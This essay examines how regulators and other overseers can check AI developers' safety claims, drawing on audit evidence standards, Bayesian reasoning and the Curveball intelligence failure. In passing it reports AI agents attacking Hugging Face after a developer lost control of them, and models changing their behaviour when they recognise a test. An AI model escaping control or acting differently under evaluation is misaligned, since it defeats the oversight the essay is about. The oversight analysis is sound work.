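# Checking AI developers' safety documents against independent evidence

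## What do AI developers say about safety, and who has to decide whether to believe it?

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of AI models comes from the developers. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities (helping someone make a biological weapon, say, or breaking into computer networks), decides what protections it needs, and publishes its own account of the tests and the protections. A safety document is any text in which a developer states how dangerous its model is or what it does about the danger. An overseer is anyone who must decide whether to rely on a safety document, such as a regulator, a court, a government department buying the model, or an insurer pricing a policy. Most overseers can't repeat the developer's work, so they have to judge how much of the account to believe and where else to look for evidence.

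### The documents

The most familiar safety document is the system card, a report on test results and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is typical, though newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. The card reports how often GPT-5 gets facts wrong, how often it misrepresents what it has done, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

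The card is based on a safety framework, the developer's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the "High" category for biology and chemistry, which activated a set of safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

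A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic published one on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its makers would reject) as low, up from very low in February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), goes through the argument step by step. Anthropic divides the possible harm into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it argues that the harm is unlikely, small, or something its staff would probably stop. It also claims that it has thought of enough scenarios. Anthropic concedes that if its models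 turned out to be good at acting covertly, many of its other claims would fail too.

Developers give other safety documents to governments, and the public sees little of them. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and exempts those summaries from public-records requests. Developers also answer officials' questions, sometimes incompletely. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, from inside OpenAI's research environment. California's Attorney General investigated and sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more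 than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. Anthropic has faced a milder complaint about incomplete answers. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three security incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

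### Five kinds of claim

It makes more sense to judge a 186-page document claim by claim than to believe or disbelieve it as a whole. A claim here means one checkable statement taken from a safety document. Claims differ a good deal in what it would take to refute them, and the GPT-5 card has examples of five kinds.

| Kind of claim | OpenAI's words | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
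| Measured result | "gpt-5-thinking has a hallucination rate 65% smaller than OpenAI o3" | A rerun on the same prompts, with the same grader, that gives a clearly different figure |
| Description of a procedure | "We evaluate completions using LLM-based grading models." | Test logs showing that some other method produced the grades |
| Safeguard in place | "we switch browsing to only access cached copies of web pages" | A live request to a web server at a moment when the switch should be on |
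| Judgement of overall risk | "treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain" | Trials in which novices get no further with the model than without it |
| Promise | "We will follow up with a fix to improve these behaviors." | Later versions with the same fault, though OpenAI set no deadline |

The measured result is in one sense the firmest of these, but the prompts came from OpenAI's own users, so outsiders don't have them, and a language model did the grading. OpenAI checked the grader against people and found that they agreed 75% of the time. Its staff then looked at the disagreements and concluded, perhaps rightly, that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. Even if the 65% figure is perfectly reproducible, it could mislead if the grader marks one model's typical errors more leniently than the other's. Whether OpenAI got the number right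 is a separate question from whether it measures what an overseer cares about.

An outsider can test OpenAI's safeguard for connectors, which link the model to things like a user's email. OpenAI says that once the model has called a connector, it can open only stored copies of web pages, so that a malicious page can't get it to send out private data through a live request. A tester could put a page on a server, have the model read a mailbox and then visit the page, and check the server's log. A single request from the model would refute the claim as stated, while a thousand visits without one would support it for the settings tested. The safeguard could still be off in other settings, as Anthropic's bioweapon filters were for contractors' chats until April 2026.

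Judgements of overall risk are much harder to check. A year without a catastrophe is the likely outcome whether the risk is very low, low or moderate. It is more useful for an overseer to examine the argument for a risk rating than the rating itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That finding does not establish whether the risk was very low.

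The main problem with companies' safety promises is that many are worded too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies attach phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to their largest commitments, such as pausing development, and often promise to develop a protection without specifying it. The researchers also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do.

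### Why closer reading is not enough

A careful reader can notice a vague promise or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but not a test that the developer never ran, or ran and didn't report.

The GPT-5 card shows how ordinary these choices are. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on the most powerful setting of the model, gpt-5-thinking-pro, because it considered the results for the standard setting "strong proxies". It planned to replace one older set of published tests, on which its models score almost perfectly, with a harder one. It described some of its defences against malicious web content but withheld others because attackers also read system cards. Each decision has a respectable reason, but readers have only OpenAI's word that the reason was good enough.

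Developers also choose the timing of their reports. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, a month before publication, and a month is a long time in this field. The report also covered an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, so outsiders can't buy access and test it.

Confidentiality also makes safety documents harder for the public to check. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from the public version of its pilot risk report where it thought they would help people misuse its models, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It gave the full text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. That is good practice, but the public has to trust METR about what was removed.

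*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more can't solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. It says public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Even when a developer gives outsiders access, it can strongly influence when they get it, what they examine and what they publish. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the paper's proposed remedy of more auditing, but its diagnosis doesn't depend on that remedy.

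The best argument for believing developers is that they volunteer a lot of bad news. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that one version had got worse at following its instruction hierarchy, the rules for whose instructions take priority. Anthropic's August report moderately improved Thezvi's opinion of the company, largely because it disclosed alarming things the company could have kept quiet. But Thezvi's opinion improved only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't establish from the report itself.

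### What the law requires

Until recently most of this was voluntary. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model it must publish, in a system card or a separate document, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

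California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

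This ban is narrow. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and that results from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A false claim about a model's hallucination rate would usually fall outside the rule, though older law may cover it (the complaint against OpenAI cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance). The ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only large ones. A company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to third parties. For a model kept in-house, like Anthropic's Model 2, the public gets the company's general framework, which must cover internal use. The risk summaries and any incident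 reports go to the state in confidence.

California legislators had considered a stronger law. One Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Another records the amendments that added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

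An early dispute shows how vague frameworks can make developers' legal obligations vague too. Fortune reported that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Since the law penalises developers for breaking their own rules, a developer with vaguer rules runs less legal risk.

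The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ban on false statements, with the same exemption, almost word for word. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will be able to write further reporting rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment lowered these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

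The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, and that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Act as adopted in 2024 addresses false statements mainly when providers make them to the regulator. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Covering incomplete information is important because much of the difficulty lies in what developers leave out. The Commission's power to impose these fines applies from 2 August 2026.

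### Where else an overseer can look

All of these laws give developers a reason to be truthful, but penalties work only if someone finds the false statements. To find them, an overseer needs to receive information about a claim through more than one route, or evidence channel. A channel is independent if its errors do not come from the developer or from another channel already counted. Corroboration is support for a claim from a channel independent of the one the claim came through.

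A lot of apparent corroboration doesn't meet that definition. Suppose a newspaper prints OpenAI's 65% figure, a ministry copies it into a briefing, and an insurer cites the ministry. If OpenAI miscounted, they are all wrong, and the overseer still has only one source. An outside laboratory that measured the rate with its own prompts and its own marker would be a second source. If it used OpenAI's marker, it could catch an arithmetic error but would repeat any bias in the marking, so independence depends on which error the overseer is worried about. Financial auditors, who have long dealt with clients that report on themselves, rank evidence partly by where it comes from.

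An overseer can check AI developers' claims through four outside channels, at least in principle. Outsiders can test the model, which works well for checking measured results and safeguards. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can see whether staff followed the procedure they described. Public records that the developer does not control can show when an event happened or contradict the company's account of it. Another regulator may be able to confirm a fact from confidential filings, provided it did more than take the developer's word for it.

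## How do auditors rank evidence by where it comes from?

Auditors of company accounts face much the same problem as overseers of AI developers. The company wrote the accounts, keeps most of the records behind them and wants a favourable verdict. Auditors have had more than a century to work out how far to trust such records and what to check them against. In the US, their rules on evidence are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Canada, Australia and many other countries use versions of ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). *1051 Sufficient appropriate audit evidence*, part of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's manual for government auditors, reproduces much of the Canadian version.

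### How much evidence, and how good

The PCAOB requires an auditor's evidence to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of a false statement is higher, and less where the evidence is better. Relevance is how directly the evidence bears on the claim, and reliability is how far the auditor can trust its source and handling. Suppose a respected laboratory measures how often a model refuses plain requests for help with a weapon. The measurement may be very reliable, but it has little relevance to a claim that skilled attackers can't get round the refusals.

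Relevance also depends on whether the auditor suspects the company of overstating something or leaving it out. ISA 500, as reproduced by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, illustrates this with a company's debts to its suppliers. If the auditor suspects the debts are overstated, it makes sense to check the ones in the books. If the auditor suspects some are missing, checking those is no use, and the auditor should look at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments. An overseer reading a safety document is usually worried about omissions, and rerunning the published tests won't show whether the developer left something out. To look for unreported incidents, the overseer would do better to start from the developer's raw logs, or from complaints by companies whose systems a model had reached.

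The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", while ISA 500 uses the milder "may not". In a made-up example of the lenient grading that could distort OpenAI's 65% figure, two models each get 10% of facts wrong. The developer's automatic grader catches all of the older model's errors but misses four in ten of the newer model's, so the newer model appears to have an error rate of 6%, a 40% improvement. Increasing the test from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 reduces the chance variation in each figure from roughly one percentage point to roughly a tenth of a point, which makes the false improvement look more certain without correcting it.

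### What makes a source reliable

In paragraph .08 of AS 1105, the PCAOB sets out general rules for reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions. Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can edit a record. ISA 500 has nearly the same list, plus a preference for documents over spoken evidence, so notes from a meeting are more reliable than someone's later spoken account of it. For an AI test, the original would be the full log of prompts, answers and grades, and a chart in a system card would be a rather distant copy.

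Under AS 1105, answers from company personnel can't by themselves support a conclusion that a control works. ISA 500 adds that such answers may reveal a false statement but ordinarily can't establish that there isn't one. Anthropic's answers to Rep. Casar's office are evidence of this kind. If the company had replied that the three security incidents it had disclosed were the only ones, an overseer would still have needed to see the records, whereas an admission of a fourth would have been strong evidence.

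Auditors must also weigh any restrictions or disclaimers that come with a third party's evidence. In AI, the developer often imposes these restrictions through its agreement with an outside tester. If several laboratories test a model and the developer can block publication, three favourable reports are weaker evidence for an overseer than they would be if the laboratories had been free to publish anything they found.

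When two sources conflict, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict, not simply accept the higher-ranked source, and to consider how the conflict affects the rest of the audit. If a developer reports three incidents and a cloud provider's records show five, the overseer has to find out why. The two may define "incident" differently. But if the developer's logging has gaps, every other claim that depends on the same logs is in doubt. Under the international rules, an auditor who can't get enough evidence on an important point must qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one. Management's refusal to confirm something in writing also counts as evidence.

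### Outside evidence that the company hands over

Some evidence, such as a supplier's invoice or a bank's payment data, originates outside the company but reaches the auditor through it, so the company could have changed it. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers such information when it is in electronic form. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, then test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. According to the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The board added that it won't fault an auditor for skipping the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable.

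The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) works through some cases. In the easiest, many unrelated vendors send small invoices and the company files them unchanged, so the auditor needs no separate test. In another, the company's software converts a daily feed of payments from its bank, so the auditor does need a test, and might compare a selection of payments with bank statements already found to be reliable. In a third, the company supplies a file of tax rates, and the auditor compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites.

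An outside test that a developer quotes in its own system card has the same structure, although .10A itself applies only to financial audits. The laboratory produced the finding, but the developer decided which findings to include, cut them down to a paragraph or two and perhaps reworded them. An overseer who counts that paragraph as independent evidence is trusting the developer's editing. The easiest check is to compare it with the laboratory's own report, as in the tax example. The developer is most likely to have left out caveats, such as that the laboratory had only a few days or tested an earlier version. If the laboratory hasn't published a report, the overseer can ask it for one. The exemption for remote possibilities would rarely apply, because shortening a report already changes it, and one finding about weapons matters far more than one small invoice.

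If the quotation is faithful, the overseer still has to judge the laboratory. Developers commission a fair amount of outside testing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples Apollo Research's tests for scheming and deception and the security company Irregular's assessments of models' hacking abilities. The closest equivalent in accounting is a specialist whom the company employs or engages, such as a property valuer. In an appendix to AS 1105, the PCAOB tells auditors to assess the specialist's skill and whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgement through payment, contracts or other ties. Auditors must also evaluate the specialist's data, assumptions and methods. They need more persuasive evidence about the specialist's work when the company has more influence over the specialist.

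### Writing to the outsider directly

An auditor can avoid the company's editing by getting an external confirmation, a written answer sent directly to the auditor by an outside party who knows the fact. For example, a bank might confirm a balance, or a customer might confirm a debt. American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939 (PCAOB, 2023). The profession adopted the rule in response to the fraud at McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had failed to detect that its reported inventories and customer debts were false.

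The PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2310*, requires the auditor to choose what to confirm, send the request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly from it. The case of Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, shows how a confirmation can be faked when the auditor leaves part of this process to the company. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, took millions of dollars of customers' money, and its 2011 accounts were more than $215 million too high. The CFTC (2013), the US regulator of futures markets, found that Peregrine's auditor had let the company's accounting staff prepare the bank confirmation and identify the recipient. The auditor mailed it to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, and Wasendorf returned it with a bank employee's forged signature.

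This evidence was worthless because the company had supplied the address, yet it was excellent by the general rules of paragraph .08. It was a document, apparently from an independent bank, and it came directly back to the auditor. Accounting Today's *The End of a 20-Year-Old Fraud* cites press reports that Wasendorf realised the fraud couldn't last much longer once regulators pressed for electronic confirmations. False bank balances also brought down the German payments company Wirecard in 2020.

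An overseer could use the same method to check an outside test of a model. It would write to the laboratory at an address it had found itself and ask which version was tested, when and with what access, what the laboratory concluded, and whether the developer had asked for changes. These open questions resemble what auditors call a blank form, on which the other party fills in the figure. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may provide more reliable evidence than asking someone to agree with a stated figure, but may get fewer replies because they take more effort to complete.

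Some of the PCAOB's other rules on confirmation would carry over. If the reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the outside party to send it again. A purely spoken reply counts as no reply. Auditors may not send requests through an intermediary whose controls the company can override, so an overseer following this rule couldn't use a portal that the developer runs. The board also treats silence as weak evidence. A request that asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees is never enough on its own, because people who don't answer may not have read it. If no outside tester has publicly contradicted a system card, that is similarly weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the testers have signed confidentiality agreements.

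### Six pieces of evidence about one claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon. An overseer might have any of the following six pieces of evidence, listed roughly from least to most reliable under the auditors' rules.

| Item | How an auditor would treat it | What the overseer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A survey in the system card, in which the developer's staff say the model helps little | As answers from company staff (.17), never enough alone | Who answered, the exact question, and any dissenting replies |
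| The developer's own test result, in the system card | As information the company produced (.10) | Whether the logs are complete and accurate, and who could edit them |
| An outside laboratory's test, as the developer quotes it in the system card | As outside information that came through the company (.10A) | Whether the quotation matches the laboratory's own report, including its caveats |
| The laboratory's own report, which the developer paid for and could redact | As the work of a company's specialist (Appendix A), subject to restrictions (.08) | The contract, the laboratory's skill and methods, and what the developer removed |
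| The laboratory's written answer to the overseer's questions | As an external confirmation (AS 2310) | That the overseer chose the recipient and that the reply came straight back |
| A test that the overseer ran itself | As direct evidence (.08) | Whether its testers had enough skill, time and access, and the same version that users get |

Three of these items, the quotation, the laboratory's report and its written answer, come from a single experiment. An overseer who moves from the quotation to the report and then to the answer becomes surer of what the laboratory found, but the finding is no more likely to be right. The three items together therefore count as only one outside test.

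Relevance can also reverse the order. The overseer's own test of a public model has almost no bearing on a model that the developer keeps in-house, like Anthropic's Model 2, for which the staff survey may be the best evidence available. In *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021), the PCAOB's staff advise that highly relevant information from a less reliable source may need further evidence to support it, as may less relevant information from a more reliable one.

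### Making the developer's own data more reliable

Most of what an overseer has will be the developer's own data. An auditor who wants to rely on company data must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over both. Completeness is harder for an outsider to test, because a random sample of a developer's incident reports is of limited use if staff never logged some incidents.

Gomez and colleagues examine how AI developers could strengthen those controls by setting up an internal audit function, a team that checks a company's risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Such teams are standard at listed companies and financial firms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, but lets them decide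 how to do this.

Such a team could check the models, for example whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how a model behaves in practice. It could check the systems around them, such as logging, access controls and incident response. Or it could check how the company makes decisions, including who can override a decision not to release a model. Gomez and colleagues think that checks on models show the danger most directly, but cost a lot and go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. For an overseer, the checks on logging and access may be the most valuable, because many claims in a safety document depend on the logs and outsiders can't easily tell whether the logs are complete.

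Annual internal audits may be too infrequent. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that developers released major models about every 110 days, which would mean more than three new models between audits. In-house auditors pose less risk of leaks than outside firms but are less independent. The paper also discusses a mixed arrangement, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. It sets out these options without reporting how internal audit has worked at an AI company, so the case for its benefits there still rests mostly on analogy with other industries. Even a good internal audit team works for the developer, so by the auditors' ranking its reports would be a better grade of inside evidence, and an overseer would still want to test some of them.

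### Where AI differs from accounting

Accounting rules define revenue and debt, so two competent auditors with the same records should reach similar answers. There is no agreed definition of significant help to a novice making a weapon. If a developer and an outside laboratory report different results, each may have correctly measured a different thing. Auditors respond to conflicting evidence by checking further, but here that might never settle the disagreement.

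Accounts also mostly record things that have already happened, while a safety claim is largely about what a model will do in future. But accounts contain estimates too, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, and these have their own international standard, ISA 540. According to an IAASB survey about that standard, which Australia's standard-setter AUASB (2026) reproduces, auditors must examine the methods, data and assumptions behind an estimate and evaluate the evidence both for and against it. These requirements are a better guide to checking a risk rating than the rules on bank balances. However, the IAASB strengthened the standard in 2018 partly because inspectors kept criticising auditors' work on estimates. A bank also eventually finds out how many of its loans went bad, but there may never be a comparable test of an estimate that a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance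 of happening this year.

Even the overseer's own test is weaker for models than for accounts, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, while a bank balance stays the same when someone checks it. The PCAOB warns of a similar problem with people, who may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. Testers of AI models also often choose prompts because they look risky, and auditors are not allowed to project results from specially chosen items onto all the rest. A 2% failure rate on such prompts is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

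Even in accounting, the auditors' ranking is only a presumption. In ISA 500 the IAASB warns of "important exceptions", such as an independent source who doesn't know the subject. The PCAOB's staff guidance on outside sources tells auditors to consider a source's expertise, whether a regulator oversees it, and its ties to the company. Expertise and independence are hard to combine in AI, because the people who know a model best usually work for its developer. An outside laboratory with two weeks' access may fail to draw out an ability that the developer's engineers could demonstrate in an afternoon. If the laboratory then reported that it found nothing dangerous, its report would be independent and honest but could be badly misleading.

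The IAASB is revising ISA 500, and the draft would have auditors look at more than where evidence comes from. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, which at present they must only consider. They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter for their purpose: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. For a system card, the doubt is nearly always about completeness and rarely about authenticity. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the final standard, and auditors would start using it about 18 months later at the earliest.

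A ranking by source also leaves out whether a statement helps or hurts the party making it. Suppose a developer reports that its own model helped novices with a weapon, and an outside laboratory reports that it found no such danger. The general rules rank the developer's report lower because it is inside evidence, but most people would sensibly believe it, since the developer had strong reasons to keep quiet. To account for those reasons, an overseer needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

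## How much should a second source change an overseer's mind?

An overseer can work out how far to move with Bayes' rule, which takes one multiplication. The starting point is the prior odds, meaning how likely the claim seemed before the new evidence arrived:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the claim is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75%.

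### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer states that a safeguard stops its model from helping with biological weapons, and the overseer starts at even odds that the safeguard works. A developer with a working safeguard will nearly always vouch for it, say with probability 0.95. A developer with a broken one might well vouch for it too, say with probability 0.60, because it hasn't found the fault or would rather not mention it. The statement is therefore 1.58 times as likely if the safeguard works (0.95/0.60), which raises the overseer's confidence from 50% to only 61%.

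An outside laboratory then tries to get past the safeguard and reports that it held. Suppose a working safeguard passes this test with probability 0.9, because the laboratory sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a breach, and a broken one passes with probability 0.2, because the laboratory can miss the flaw. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which raises the odds that the safeguard works to about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%. A failed test would have had a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, and lowered the probability to about 17%.

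How much a passed test should count depends on how well the laboratory finds holes. With a miss rate of 0.2, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 1/0.2, or 5, even if the laboratory never failed a working safeguard. Halving the miss rate to 0.1 would double the ratio from 4.5 to 9. An overseer with time to ask the laboratory one question should therefore probably ask how often it would pass a safeguard that doesn't work. The overseer's initial confidence also matters. Someone who began at 10% rather than 50% would reach only 44% on the same two pieces of evidence.

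### When the second test repeats the first

Suppose a second laboratory runs a test of the same quality, and the safeguard passes again. If the two tests are independent, the overseer multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by 4.5 again, which raises the probability to 97%. But the second test might have been bound to give the same result as the first, whether or not the safeguard works. We write *c* for the chance of that, *p* for the probability of a pass if the safeguard works, and *q* for the probability of a pass if it doesn't.

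If the safeguard works, the first test passes with probability *p*. The second then passes for certain if it is a repeat, and with probability *p* if it isn't, which comes to *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. The same reasoning with *q* covers a broken safeguard. The likelihood ratio for two passes is therefore:

(*p* ÷ *q*) × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*) ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*)

With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, the probability of two passes is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 if the safeguard works and 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.168 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for the two passes together is 5.25, only slightly more than the 4.5 from one test, and the overseer ends up 89% confident that the safeguard works.

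| Chance that the second test repeats the first | What the second pass multiplies the odds by | Probability that the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% |

If the second laboratory's test has a 0.5 chance of repeating the first, its pass provides exactly as much evidence as the developer's own word. Adding more laboratories of this kind strengthens the evidence slowly. If each later test has a 0.8 chance of repeating the first, ten passes have a combined likelihood ratio of about 18, which is less than the 20 from two independent passes.

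If the first test passes but the second fails, the second clearly wasn't a repeat, so (1 − *c*) appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels out. The overseer's confidence drops from 88% to 47%, whatever the value of *c*. So if a second laboratory used the developer's equipment, an overseer can sensibly discount its agreement but shouldn't apply the same discount to a fault it finds.

AI tests can overlap in several ways. Two laboratories may use the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and both will miss any type of attack it leaves out. They may also both use the developer's harness, the software that sends prompts to the model, runs its tools and records its answers. A harness that cuts off long answers would make the model look weaker to everyone who used it.

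Laboratories may also share an endpoint (the network address through which testers reach the model), which is harder to notice. If the developer's test endpoint runs an extra filter that customers' versions lack, ten laboratories using ten different methods will all test the wrong system. Finally, the developer may give every laboratory the same briefing. If they are all told that the main worry is novices asking about well-known pathogens, they might not test for anything else.

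Nobody can measure *c* exactly, but the overseer can ask how likely the second laboratory would be to miss a broken safeguard that the first had missed. In the example that probability is 0.84, compared with 0.2 for an independent test. It may also depend on the type of fault. The fact that both laboratories used the same endpoint matters little if the worry is cleverly worded prompts, but it matters a great deal if customers might be getting a different safeguard from the one tested.

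### Curveball

The best-known case of one source passing for many comes from the American intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American intelligence assessment, stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and that it had mobile facilities for making them. The estimate attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources, but a commission that later investigated the failure found that the claim rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

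Curveball had defected to Germany. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005), German intelligence passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA unit that handled the reports saw itself as a conduit and did not try to check him. The National Security Archive recounts that the CIA never had direct contact with him, and that the only American official who had ever seen him came away with doubts.

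Three other people each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. American intelligence had already declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and it went into the estimate. Another took back his account in October 2003. The CIA formally judged Curveball's reporting to be fabricated in May 2004. By then, investigators in Iraq had searched for mobile weapons plants and found none. They concluded that two suspicious trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

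A hundred reports from one person should count as roughly one source, because if he is lying they are all likely to be false. If an analyst treated them as independent and gave each a ratio of only 1.1, multiplying the ratios would produce odds of almost 14,000 to 1. No analyst did this calculation, but the commission describes a similar effect on readers. Its *Overview of the Report* criticises the CIA's daily briefs to the president and other senior officials, whose "drumbeat of repetition" gave an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. Even the head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans assumed that other evidence supported the estimate, so he passed on warnings about Curveball but did not think them very important.

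Some of the supposed corroboration also had little relevance. Analysts pointed out that other intelligence matched the places Curveball described. A CIA manager who doubted him replied that this showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work.

Analysts also found ways to discount evidence against Curveball. Images of one site showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, and some analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. This wasn't far-fetched, since Iraq had hidden weapons before. But the likelihood ratio compares how probable a wall there was if Curveball was right with how probable it was if he was wrong. Iraq might have put up a fake wall if he was right, but a real wall would be unsurprising if he was wrong, so the images should still have counted against him.

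### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services use a system called the Admiralty code, which is meant to keep a source's reputation separate from the merits of its report. British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer grades the source from A (completely reliable) through C (fairly reliable) to E (unreliable), based largely on its record, or F if there isn't enough of a record to judge. The officer grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) through 3 (possibly true) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can yet judge its truth. A surprising, unsupported report from a good source might therefore get B5.

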